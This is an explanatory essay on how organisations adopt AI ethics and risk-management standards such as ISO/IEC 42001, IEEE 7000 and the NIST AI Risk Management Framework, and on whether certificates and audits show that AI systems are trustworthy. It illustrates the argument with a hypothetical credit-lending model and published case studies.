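# How organisations adopt AI ethics and risk management standards, and whether this makes their AI systems trustworthy

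## Standards, certificates, audits and what trustworthiness means

Standards for AI ethics and risk management are published documents that set out how an organisation should build, buy or run AI responsibly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards on information technology. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own series, as does the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies adopt these standards because a customer or regulator wants them to, or because their staff need a method. Some also pay for a certificate or an audit, which is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria.

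Someone affected by an AI system, such as a loan applicant, would want to know what standards, certificates and audits reveal about that system. *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, a white paper from DNV, a large company that sells certificates, lists "demonstration and communication of the trustworthiness of an organization's AI systems" among the main objectives of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Whether a certificate can demonstrate trustworthiness depends on the kind of standard it is based on, who did the checking and what they looked at.

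### Four kinds of document

A leaflet on how to choose and fit a bicycle helmet is guidance, because it offers recommendations and sets no requirements that anyone could fail to meet.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, handles risk and improves. A familiar example is ISO 9001, which covers quality. A helmet factory that follows it keeps written procedures, deals with complaints and reviews its own mistakes, but can still consistently make mediocre helmets. *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes such standards as a basis for confidence that an organisation's goals are appropriate and that it will achieve them, though the organisation still sets those goals itself.

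A product standard sets requirements for the helmet itself, such as how much of the head the shell covers, how the strap fastens and what the label must show. A performance threshold is a numerical limit that the helmet must meet. For example, under the European standard EN 1078, a dummy head dropped inside the helmet must not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

Thresholds are usually in product standards, but a standard can also require a maker to measure something without setting a threshold. This is common with AI because there are few agreed thresholds. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) leaves both the choice of metrics and the threshold values to human judgement.

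### Who checks, and who pays

The general term for checking is conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the trade uses, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". (Oddly, the vocabulary leaves "conformity" undefined and does not deal with "compliance" at all.) It sorts the checkers by their interest in the result:

- In a first-party assessment, the helmet maker checks its own helmets. Hiring a consultant to do it changes nothing, so long as the consultant acts for the maker and under its control.
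- In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest. A retailer that sends people to the factory before placing an order is one example. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and some regulators here, since they act on users' behalf.
- In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the maker and has no user's interest either.

International standards must be worded so that any of these parties could do the checking, a rule that ANSI calls the "neutrality principle". A claim to meet a standard therefore does not by itself show who checked, or whether anyone did.

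It also doesn't specify how they checked. Testing follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the thing itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of a blood test. An auditor gathers information and judges how far it shows that the requirements are met. In an audit of a management system, much of that information comes from records and interviews. An independent auditor can therefore examine a helmet factory's records very strictly without ever testing a helmet.

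Certification is a third party's written statement that something meets stated requirements, within a stated scope and period. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so no company is strictly "certified by ISO". Certification bodies issue the certificates, and ISO's *How to become a certification body* describes these bodies as largely private. National accreditation bodies, such as ACCREDIA in Italy and ENAC in Spain, formally recognise certification bodies as competent and impartial. They typically audit each certification body every year, according to DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, and can withdraw accreditation from one that falls short.

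Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated became the international association of accreditation bodies on 1 January 2026, when it took over from two older organisations, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. ENAC counts 156 accreditation bodies among the association's first members. Accreditation is not compulsory for certification bodies. ISO advises buyers to check for it, but adds that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable.

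Organisations pay for the text of the standard, and the nine pages of ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) cost 43 Swiss francs. An organisation that wants a certificate also pays the certification body that audits it, and the certification body pays fees to the accreditation body that oversees it. This conflict of interest is well known in the trade. The rulebook for certification bodies, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2011), acknowledged that the client's payment is "a potential threat to impartiality", and the 2015 edition kept the point.

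A table of conflicts of interest that ACCREDIA (2019) drew up for its own assessors shows how an accreditation body handles the threat in practice. A certification body may not advise on management systems, and it may not certify an organisation within two years of carrying out that organisation's internal audits. More surprisingly, it may depend on a single client for its income, provided it addresses the danger in its own risk analysis, in which case ACCREDIA monitors it more closely. Some prohibitions are hard to enforce. A certification body that lends a client a data protection officer must wait two years before certifying that client, but ACCREDIA concedes that assessors would find it "almost impossible" to spot such a deal in the accounts they see.

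Even if everyone in the chain behaves well, a management-system certificate does not directly cover the products that come out of that system. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015) lists three things the certificate demonstrates: that the management system conforms to the requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect.

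### Trust and trustworthiness

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a nine-page vocabulary, gives the official ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology, a working group chose that wording after collecting existing definitions and looking for what they had in common.

The word "verifiable" makes this definition demanding, because ISO/IEC explains it as covering measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. A system that behaves well does not qualify without such evidence. "Stakeholders' expectations" is looser, because stakeholders expect different things. A lender's shareholders expect few defaults and an applicant expects not to be turned away for a bad reason, so one credit model can satisfy the shareholders while failing the applicant.

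NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. It also warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of these, so excellent security cannot make up for an unfair model.

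Trust, by contrast, is the attitude of the person who relies on the system, and that person may be wrong. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture at Gresham College in London, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate focused heavily on trust and very little on trustworthiness. Pollsters can measure trust easily. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures don't show which doctors or journalists deserve trust, which is much harder to find out because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and trusting him more would not have helped them. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that the proper aim is instead "intelligently placed and intelligently refused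 trust".

On this account, an audit should give organisations a reason to behave well, by exposing those that do not, and give outsiders evidence they can use. O'Neill thinks some systems of accountability fail at one of these and some at both. Targets can distract staff from their work, so that they end up "watching the boxes and not the patient". Medical consent forms can fail to give patients usable evidence. Even if the doctor is entirely trustworthy, a patient who cannot follow the form has no way to tell. O'Neill thinks an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

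DNV's white paper says companies must bridge a "trust gap" between the developers and the users of AI if they want to sell, but the gap ought to remain if the system is poor. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, add that people should decide whether to trust someone on specific matters. A borrower could sensibly trust a lender to keep data secure and still doubt its assessment of the self-employed. They also observe that in many failures of trustworthiness, one side exploits the other's lack of knowledge. An AI developer usually knows far more about a model than the people it affects.

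Some would object to calling any AI system trustworthy. Trust between persons is the dominant paradigm in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although philosophers also write about trust in groups, governments and other institutions. On a common account, a trustworthy person is reliable for the right sort of reason, such as goodwill towards those who depend on them. That explains why someone can be betrayed by a friend who lets them down but not by a ladder that breaks. If this is right, a credit model can be reliable, but only the people and institutions behind it can be trustworthy, and calling the model trustworthy risks relieving them of responsibility.

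But engineers use "trustworthiness" in a different sense, which doesn't require a system to have motives. ISO/IEC explicitly applies the term to products, services, technology and data as well as to organisations. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adopts the ISO/IEC definition and turns it into eight things to assess in a working system, including robustness and human oversight.

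This defence of the usage succeeds, since a technical field may define its terms. But the objection still has a point about responsibility. O'Neill's tests for a trustworthy person are competence, honesty and reliability. Competence and reliability apply fairly easily to a credit model, but honesty applies to the lender, which has to answer for it if someone has misled an applicant about how the model works. The lender and the model therefore need separate judgements. A management-system certificate is evidence about the lender, but the applicant's credit decision depends on the model.

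### Five premises between the certificate and the system

To get from "this organisation complies with the standard" to "this system is trustworthy", all of the following must hold:

1. The standard covers what matters.
2. The organisation does what it documents.
3. The check would reveal it if the organisation did not.
4. The process yields a system with the required properties.
5. The finding still holds for the current version and use.

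An argument that depends on five premises can be doubtful even when each premise is fairly safe. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%. Real premises are probably not independent, since a company that fakes its records is also more likely to steer its auditor away from them. If a premise is false, the certificate no longer gives a reason to think the system is good, though the system may still be good.

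A hypothetical lender shows how each can fail. For ten years it has made small loans to salaried employees, and it has trained a credit model on their repayment records. The model treats a sharp fall in monthly income as a bad sign, which is sensible for salaried people because it often means a lost job. The lender holds a management-system certificate covering its use of AI. It then offers the same loans to delivery couriers, whose income varies widely from month to month for reasons unrelated to whether they repay. The model rejects 30 of every 100 couriers who would have repaid, compared with 5 of every 100 such salaried applicants.

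Perhaps the standard never covered this. It may require the lender to set criteria for its models and test against them, without specifying the criteria. The lender chose overall accuracy, which barely changed because couriers are a small share of applicants. The auditor found that the lender had set criteria and that its models had passed the tests. Raza and colleagues identify the same gap in governance frameworks generally, which typically prescribe no unified set of operational metrics.

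Or the standard was fine, but the lender did not follow its own procedure, which requires an analyst to test the model on any new customer group before launch. The launch was a week away, so the analyst copied the previous results into the form and signed it. Organisation scholars call this kind of gap between paperwork and practice decoupling. The certificate stays in force because the certification body does not know that the analyst skipped the test.

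The audit might not have caught it. ISO/IEC's 2011 rulebook states that any audit relies on sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity. If the lender has 20 such forms on file and the auditor picks 4 at random, the auditor will miss a single false form 80% of the time. If three are false, the auditor will still miss all of them about 49% of the time. Even an auditor who picks a false form sees a completed, signed document, and would have to rerun the test to learn that the numbers belong to somebody else.

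The fourth premise can fail even when everyone is honest and careful. This time the analyst runs a proper pilot. For three months the lender offers loans to couriers, lends to those the model approves, and finds that nearly all of them repay, so the model passes. But the couriers the model refused never got a loan, so the lender cannot tell which of them would have repaid and were wrongly refused. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them anyway, which costs money and which its procedure does not require. The underlying fault is a system that generalises poorly to data beyond its training, which NIST says creates risk and reduces trustworthiness. A good process makes such faults less likely but cannot rule them out. Even if the model does treat couriers properly, the lender cannot verify this, which is a second problem under the definition of trustworthiness in ISO/IEC TS 5723.

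Timing alone can also make the argument fail. Suppose the audit took place in March, when the lender served only salaried customers, and the auditor's findings were all correct. The lender then began serving couriers in June. Certification audits typically happen once a year, so nobody outside the lender would check again until the following March, and the certificate, whose scope is "consumer lending", would still cover the new business. If the lender also retrained its model every month, the next audit would examine the twelfth version since the one audited in March.

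## Ethics in design: IEEE 7000 and AstraZeneca's ethics audit

The lender in the example above made its mistake before any auditor arrived, when it decided what its credit model should be good at without asking couriers or anyone who knew how they earn money. IEEE 7000-2021 is a standard for this early stage. It sets out how a design team should find out which values a new system will affect, such as privacy or equality, and turn them into requirements that engineers can implement and check. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

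The standard is voluntary and applies to any kind of system, with or without AI. Like a management-system standard, it sets requirements for how people work, but it covers one design project at a time. Each project team has to identify the values its product should respect, because the standard does not list values that every product must respect.

According to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022), 154 experts took part at some point in the five years of drafting, and 93% of the 77 who voted approved the standard. Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who was vice-chair of the working group and wrote the first draft, contributed most to the underlying method, Value-based Engineering. She and colleagues in Vienna also did most of the published research on the method. The main evidence for the standard therefore comes from people with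 a stake in it, although they are unusually frank about what went badly.

### From a value to a testable requirement

In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) tried the method on a telemedicine start-up while the standard was a draft. Patients would speak by video to a general practitioner, who would make a first diagnosis and refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly.

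The team begins by writing a concept of operations, a rough description of what the system will do, for whom and with what data. The start-up planned to use another company's video software and to store health records in a third company's cloud, so the description had to include both. If the cloud provider loses the records, patients will blame the start-up. The team also describes the context in which people will use the system, by visiting the place or by imagining that the service has a large share of the market. Even at this stage, the team found a conflict between specialists, who would probably expect their colleagues' ratings of them to stay confidential, and the company, which might want to make money from those ratings.

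The team then lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone who can affect the system or whom it can affect. The telemedicine list had twenty entries, including uninsured people who did not speak the national language, students who might want a sick note on exam day, and young doctors without enough of a reputation to earn a good rating. Representatives of these groups answer three questions, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy:

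- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. What good and what harm would follow if many people used the system?
- Virtue ethics is about character. What would long-term use do to the character of the people affected?
- Duty ethics is about principles that everyone should follow. Which of the participants' own principles does the system affect, and which would they want all of society to keep?

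Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the team can add a fourth question based on it.

The start-up's business plan had mentioned 12 values, mostly predictable ones such as efficiency and convenience. In answer to the three questions, participants named 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. Many of these repeated the same thought in different words, and sorting them into 14 "core values" took several days. But some were new and uncomfortable. Asked about character, participants suggested that doctors who rate each other might become competitive, greedy and dishonest.

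Privacy was one of the 14. Hardly anyone describes privacy in full when asked. Some participants wanted control over their health data, some wanted it kept secure, and others wanted to stay anonymous to the doctor. A specialist, called a Value Lead in the standard, has to recognise that these all belong to one core value and then add what the participants missed, such as the right under European data protection law to move their data elsewhere.

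Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) lists the final standard's seven criteria for this ranking. Among other things, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, the organisation must not use people merely as a means to an end, and its leaders must be able to accept personal responsibility for the ranking. The 2020 article adds that a team should sometimes conclude that it ought not to build the product.

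The team then breaks each core value into "value qualities" and writes at least one ethical value requirement for each quality. Part of the chain for privacy in the telemedicine service could look like this, with a hypothetical threshold, threat and control.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Patients can consent easily, using information that a layperson can find at once and understand |
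| Threshold | In a trial with 50 patients, at least 45 can say afterwards who will see their data |
| Threat | The consent form blocks the screen until the patient agrees |
| Control | A button for declining, as large and as easy to reach as the one for agreeing |

The threshold makes the requirement testable, since people could otherwise disagree about whether a form is "comprehensible". Spiekermann and Winkler recommend setting minimum thresholds, but the organisation chooses them, so a less scrupulous company could set the threshold at 20 patients out of 50 and pass its own test.

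In the risk-based design process, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and adds a control against each realistic threat. Most requirements need only a light version of this process. Health data needs the thorough version, because the law treats it as sensitive and a leak could seriously harm patients. For health data, the team also considers how severe the damage would be, chooses controls to match, and records the remaining risk, called residual risk. Some controls are not technical. For example, a referral doesn't help patients without insurance if no specialist will treat them at a price they can afford, so the start-up would have had to recruit specialists who would.

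The fifth process, transparency management, runs alongside the other four. Its main product is the Value Register, a numbered record that links every control to the value it protects. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that it also record who took part, who disagreed, and which executives signed off the priorities. They contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the software that misled emissions tests. An auditor would find such a register very useful for tracing a promise to a specific feature that somebody can test. However, the company still writes the register about itself.

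### What companies have done with it

The researchers advised the telemedicine CEO to put knowledge first and make the service a platform for doctors to help each other with difficult cases, which would have won support in the profession. The CEO instead put equality first, so that any patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. That meant keeping the ratings. The CEO did not want to hear that they might breed rivalry and distrust among doctors, and spent another year in talks with doctors' associations. When the associations eventually declined to cooperate, the start-up dropped the ratings.

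This is the best evidence that the method can find something important, because the participants had foreseen that the service would depend on doctors' goodwill. But it is only one case, reported by the advisers whose advice the CEO ignored, and nobody knows whether the platform for doctors would have done better. The researchers now recommend starting as early as possible, because their briefing came a year into the project, when the business idea was already fixed.

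Money was also a problem for them. The method expects a company to inspect its suppliers' systems and to turn down suppliers that refuse, but a start-up with a budget for five people cannot make a video software provider accept an inspection.

Another of the Vienna group's cases was Yoma, a platform of the UN children's agency UNICEF. Its chief technology officer estimated that the method would change "80–85%" of how one designs a system, and said they would "definitely use it again". IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, an interview with Svenja Schröder of the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut, describes a more recent commercial example. The firm is developing administrative software with an AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider, and used IEEE 7000 in a series of workshops at the start. Schröder reports that the workshops revealed risks early and built trust with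 the client's works council, which represents its employees, and that the client liked having a place to raise its worries. This account is plausible, but it is a supplier's description of its own project on the website of the body that publishes the standard, and it includes no figures on how the software turned out.

There seems to be no public count of organisations that use IEEE 7000. Few cases have been published, and most involve the Vienna group. Companies may well be using all or part of the standard without disclosing it, but the evidence published so far does not show that it is common practice.

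### Do more values make a better product?

In the most systematic test of the method, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023, *The Power of Ethics*) had 71 master's students in information systems plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear, or the telemedicine service, which its CEO presented in person. The students first drew up a product roadmap, the industry's usual planning tool, which lists features to add over time. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on moral philosophy, they went through the same product again with the three ethical questions. The telemedicine students mostly worked in pairs, so there were 54 sets of answers.

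The students' roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 ideas about values. The ethical questions prompted an average of 17.8 new ones, which were also more varied and less predictable. The roadmaps mentioned no possible harms, while the ethical analyses mentioned ten on average.

That difference is less impressive than it looks. A roadmap is a list of things to build, whereas the utilitarian question asks for harms. Every student also did the roadmap first, so they had more practice and had thought about the product for longer when they reached the ethical questions. A fairer comparison would give a second group the same extra hours and ask them what could go wrong. If they also found ten harms, the improvement would come from being asked about harms rather than from the philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler's 2022 article nevertheless cites an earlier paper from this research for "10 times more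 value harm detection" than ordinary development achieves. The published averages were ten and zero, which do not give a ratio, and "ordinary development" here means roadmaps by students.

Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and the student sample, but reply that they left weeks between the tasks, removed every repeated idea, and used students with more than 2,000 hours of training in management and IT. They also say they want to add ethical questions to roadmaps rather than replace them. The experiment is reasonably good evidence for that purpose. A team that asks these questions will probably write down problems that its roadmap leaves out.

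Using three philosophies does appear to help, since they turned up different things. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, and the virtue question produced 44 of the 47 character traits mentioned. But all three produced few ideas about the environment, which accounted for only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical analyses. About half concerned benefits or harms to individuals. The companion paper, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), found the same neglect of social and environmental values. The students were free to consider electronic waste from a talking teddy bear, for example, but didn't, and the researchers cannot tell whether the instructions or the theories were to blame.

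Teams that identify harms may also fail to act on them. Bednar's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Bridging ethics and technology design*, examined whether the same students would invest in the product they had analysed. All 18 telemedicine teams had found potential harms, and 15 of them chose to invest in the end, on the assumption that the company would make the improvements they had suggested. That could be sensible if the improvements dealt with the harms, but the teams' written reasons often ignored the harms altogether. One team listed 11 harms and 8 benefits in its analysis of character, then recommended investing because of the benefits. Another was excited about being early to a "revolutionized medical system". Six teams chose to invest at every stage.

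By contrast, the share of students who would have invested in the other two products, the courier app and the teddy bear, fell from around 90% after the roadmap to about 50 to 60% by the end. In a follow-up, 31 participants each analysed the courier app using just one of the three theories. The share willing to invest fell from 68% to 32% after the ethical analysis, then rose to around 90% for a redesigned version that included the participants' own improvements.

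So ethical analysis can change people's minds, although a good presentation by a CEO may be enough to prevent this, as Bednar suspects happened with the telemedicine teams. The rise to 90% is harder to interpret because the redesigned app existed only on paper and its judges were the people who had thought of the improvements. None of these studies tested whether the method yields better products, which would require building two versions of a system, one with the method and one without, and measuring the effects on their users.

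### Who chooses the stakeholders, and what happens to the algorithm

A company that applies IEEE 7000 draws up its own list of stakeholders and finds people to represent them. The rest of the process builds on those people's answers. In the telemedicine case, the researchers identified core values by counting how often each one came up. If two of twenty participants speak for uninsured migrants, a concern that only those two raise will rank near the bottom, however serious it is.

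The stakeholder representatives may not belong to the groups concerned. The 2020 article credits "stakeholder representatives" with the long list of telemedicine values. The 2022 article, describing a Viennese telemedicine start-up, says that innovation management students identified 54 distinct harms and 63 positive values. This is probably the same exercise, in which case students stood in for at least some of the patients and doctors. The students did well to predict trouble with the doctors, but using stand-ins is odd for a method whose main selling point is consulting the people affected.

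The developers address some of these problems. They warn that counting can hide essential values, and want the Value Lead to use judgement and then check the result with the participants. They also want companies to invite critics and campaign groups, let everyone question everything, and collect feedback after launch from people who don't use the system but are affected by it. The 2020 article even recommends that executives should not settle the ranking without the representatives' "true consent". These rules are good for a company that wants to hear about problems, but one that doesn't can invite people likely to agree with it and still produce much the same register.

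The developers are also wary of starting from a published list of AI principles. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking elderly customers around a fashion shop. One group had read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important issue. The other group had not read the list, but went to the shop and talked to customers. It concluded that helpfulness mattered most, because the customers would happily share their location if an assistant came when they needed one. Spiekermann and Winkler blame the list for narrowing the first group's view. It may have done so, but the second group's conversations with customers could explain the difference on their own. A list can also include issues that customers may not know enough to worry about, which is partly why the standard brings published principles and laws back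 in at the ranking stage.

The standard's biggest gap for AI is that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy, as its official overview states (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). Technology and Society's article explains that the working group decided early on not to focus mainly on "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because that would have considerably narrowed the standard's mission.

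If the lender had followed IEEE 7000, someone would probably have spoken up for couriers, and the register might contain a requirement that the model should not wrongly refuse them much more often than it does salaried applicants. That would be a real improvement on testing overall accuracy. But the engineers would still have to decide, without help from the standard, how large a difference to allow, how to retrain the model, and how to estimate wrongful refusals in the first place. A general standard could hardly do more, since the right technique depends on the system and changes quickly. But a buyer can't assume that a model "designed according to IEEE 7000" has been tested for fairness.

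Spiekermann and Winkler concede that many values are hard to measure, which makes it hard to prove at the end of a project that the system achieved its aims. They think engineers can still demonstrate that a system is ethical through their verifiable effort to make it so, with the Value Register as "objective proof of that intent". But a full register is evidence about the engineers, who can care a great deal and still build a consent form that patients misunderstand. Checking the form against the method's own thresholds is a better answer, because it can show whether the form works.

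### AstraZeneca audits itself against its own principles

IEEE 7000 deals with one system at a time. A large company that already runs many AI systems has the different problem of getting thousands of employees to follow the same principles. In 2020, the British-Swedish pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published principles for data and AI that commit it to AI that is private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. These principles are hard to object to, but they are too general for employees to know from them what to do in their daily work.

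Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, then both at the University of Oxford, followed AstraZeneca for twelve months and reported their observations in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). The company wrote internal compliance documents and a "playbook" of practical advice for project teams. It set up a consultancy service for staff and a board to resolve difficult cases. It then commissioned an independent audit.

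The audit was "ethics-based", meaning that it compared the organisation's behaviour with moral principles, in this case AstraZeneca's own, rather than with the law or a technical specification. An audit of this kind can reveal that a company is not doing what it promised, but not that the promises were too weak.

Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties in AstraZeneca's audit were those of running any big organisation, whereas much of the academic literature on such audits had concentrated on metrics and tools for evaluating algorithms. One difficulty was deciding what the audit should cover, which first requires deciding what counts as AI. Under a broad definition, staff have to fill in forms about ordinary statistics, while under a narrow one, a simple model that affects patients can escape review. Another was setting a common standard for a decentralised company whose parts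 do very different work. Employees also had to learn about the new rules and change their habits, which took time away from their projects.

The company also found it hard to measure outcomes. It could easily count documents and training sessions, but it was much harder to tell whether these had made its AI fairer or safer.

Mökander and Floridi wrote a second article in 2022, *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*, with three co-authors from AstraZeneca. It advises other companies to build on their existing policies, use plain and practical language, focus on managing risk when they develop or buy AI, and keep training their staff. The advice is sensible, and it comes from people who helped to design the programme they describe. Their involvement gave them access that outsiders rarely get, but it also makes their account better evidence of what such a programme involves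 than of how well it works.

### The people who do the work

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed employees at technology companies whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and summarised the results in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). They found a disconnect between company policies, daily practice and results. The interviews predate the present generation of AI systems, so they are best read as history.

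The interviewees described three obstacles. Their companies prioritised product launches, and ethics reviews that delayed a launch were unwelcome. Managers rewarded measurable results, but ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up teams, so ethics staff kept losing the colleagues who knew how a product worked and were willing to listen. With little formal authority, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion and personal relationships. Raising a problem could put their own careers at risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

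The introduction to IEEE 7000 addresses some of this by listing conditions that an organisation must meet, including senior leaders' commitment to ethical values and enough time and resources to define ethical requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler want the value expert to be a permanent member of the team rather than a consultant who leaves after the first version, and they want executives to put their own names to the priorities. If executives did so, the ethics specialist would no longer be the only person open to blame when a launch is delayed.

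But Ali and colleagues found that these conditions were missing. A company that already gives its ethics staff time, authority and a stable team will probably benefit a good deal from IEEE 7000. In other companies, ethics staff would have to run the workshops and fill in the register in the weeks before a launch, and they would still need someone else's permission to delay it.

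## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: guidance without a certificate

In 2020 the US Congress directed NIST to produce guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST held three workshops, took comments on two drafts, and published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers everything an organisation does with AI, from deciding whether it needs a model to switching one off, whereas IEEE 7000 deals with one design project at a time. Its use is voluntary, according to NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. An organisation can download it and start using it without telling anyone, and NIST does not certify organisations that use it.

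NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers organisation-wide policies, responsibilities and expectations about how staff think about risk. Map means working out what a particular system is for and whom it could affect. Measure means testing the system and monitoring it in use, and Manage means deciding what to do about the results.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a state of affairs rather than a task. For example, Govern 1.6 begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve the subcategories, which are also optional. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. Organisations can choose among the categories and, once governance is in place, perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map.

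### A loan model in four functions

Suppose the lender with the courier problem had used the framework before it launched the new loans. Its file might include these hypothetical entries.

| Subcategory | Subject | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | Inventory of AI systems | Credit model, version 12; screens all applications for small loans |
| Govern 2.3 | Executive responsibility | The head of lending signs off every new customer group |
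| Map 2.2 | Limits of the system's knowledge | Training data covers salaried borrowers only |
| Map 5.1 | Likelihood and size of each impact | Model refuses couriers who would repay: likely. They pay more elsewhere or go without |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Refuses 30% of couriers who would have repaid, and 5% of such salaried applicants |
| Measure 3.3 | Complaints and appeals | Refused applicants can ask for a human review; the lender counts successful appeals monthly |
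| Manage 1.3 | Response to high-priority risks | A loan officer decides couriers' applications until the model improves |
| Manage 2.4 | Power to switch the system off | The head of lending, within one day |

The entry for Map 2.2 might have been enough to prevent the mistake. Somebody would have had to write down that the model had been trained only on data about salaried people, and the head of lending would have had to read that before approving a launch to people without salaries.

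The fairness entry is much harder to fill in, because the lender has to lend to some of the couriers its model refuses. Suppose 1,000 couriers apply. The model approves 600, of whom 560 repay, and refuses 400. The lender picks 100 of those 400 at random and lends to them anyway; 60 repay, and the lender loses money on the other 40. That suggests that about 240 of the 400 would have repaid, so the model wrongly refused about 240 of roughly 800 good borrowers, or 30%. With a sample of only 100, the true figure could plausibly be from about 26% to 33%.

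It would be easier for the lender to record the risk as unmeasured. Measure 1.1 calls for organisations to document the risks they "will not – or cannot" measure, so the lender could write "wrongful refusals of couriers: not measured, because we do not observe repayment by people we refuse". That entry would be honest and useful to a manager who read it, but it would not help the couriers.

If the lender does pay for the experiment and finds the gap of 25 percentage points, whether it may launch depends on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow any existing law or professional guideline, and where there is none they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. A cautious lender might allow a gap of 5 points and hold back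 the launch, while a competitor with the same model and equally complete files might allow 30 points and go ahead.

NIST does say that development and deployment should stop when risks are unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. But few lenders would consider refusing a small loan that serious.

The Measure subcategories are also stricter about some qualities than others. The organisation should have "demonstrated" that a system is valid, reliable and safe, with a remaining risk no greater than its tolerance. For fairness, it should evaluate the system and document the results, and the wording for privacy and security is similarly mild. A lender therefore achieves the fairness outcome by recording the 30% and 5% figures. Only the Manage function, with the lender's own tolerance, gives it a reason to act on them.

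### Profiles, and the one for generative AI

An organisation adapts the framework to its circumstances by writing a profile. In NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a current profile describes how the organisation manages AI now, and a target profile describes how it wants to manage AI. The organisation can use the differences between the two as a to-do list. For example, a lender's current profile might record that it tests overall accuracy once a year, while its target profile might include testing for wrongful refusals in each customer group before every launch.

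NIST prescribes no template for profiles, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers one in its *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*. The writer describes the system and its expected conditions of use, states what is out of scope, and defines success. The definition of success is very useful because a lender could use it to commit to a numerical target.

Profiles can also cover a whole sector or technology. Slides by NIST staff give a "financial lending profile" as an example. If lenders, regulators and borrowers' groups agreed on a profile that set a maximum acceptable gap in wrongful refusals, it would be harder for two lenders with the same model to reach opposite conclusions.

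The main profile so far is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, for systems that produce text, images and other content. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison of governance frameworks, the technical programme manager Dhiman (2026) counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied to one of the four functions. Generative AI creates or greatly worsens some of the risks, such as "confabulation", where a model produces false statements in a confident tone. Others, including privacy and harmful bias, are familiar from older systems.

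A model that only produces a credit score is not generative, so the lender could mostly ignore this profile. The lender would need the profile if it used a chatbot to explain refusals. American lenders must give applicants the specific reasons for turning them down, and a chatbot might generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score. The lender would then have to check both the model and whether the chatbot's explanations matched it.

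### What changed by late 2026

The framework has lost some of its political backing. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 executive order that had promoted it. As Dhiman points out, this did not withdraw the framework, which never depended on the order. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), in a notice added to the online version, reports that the White House then told NIST, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

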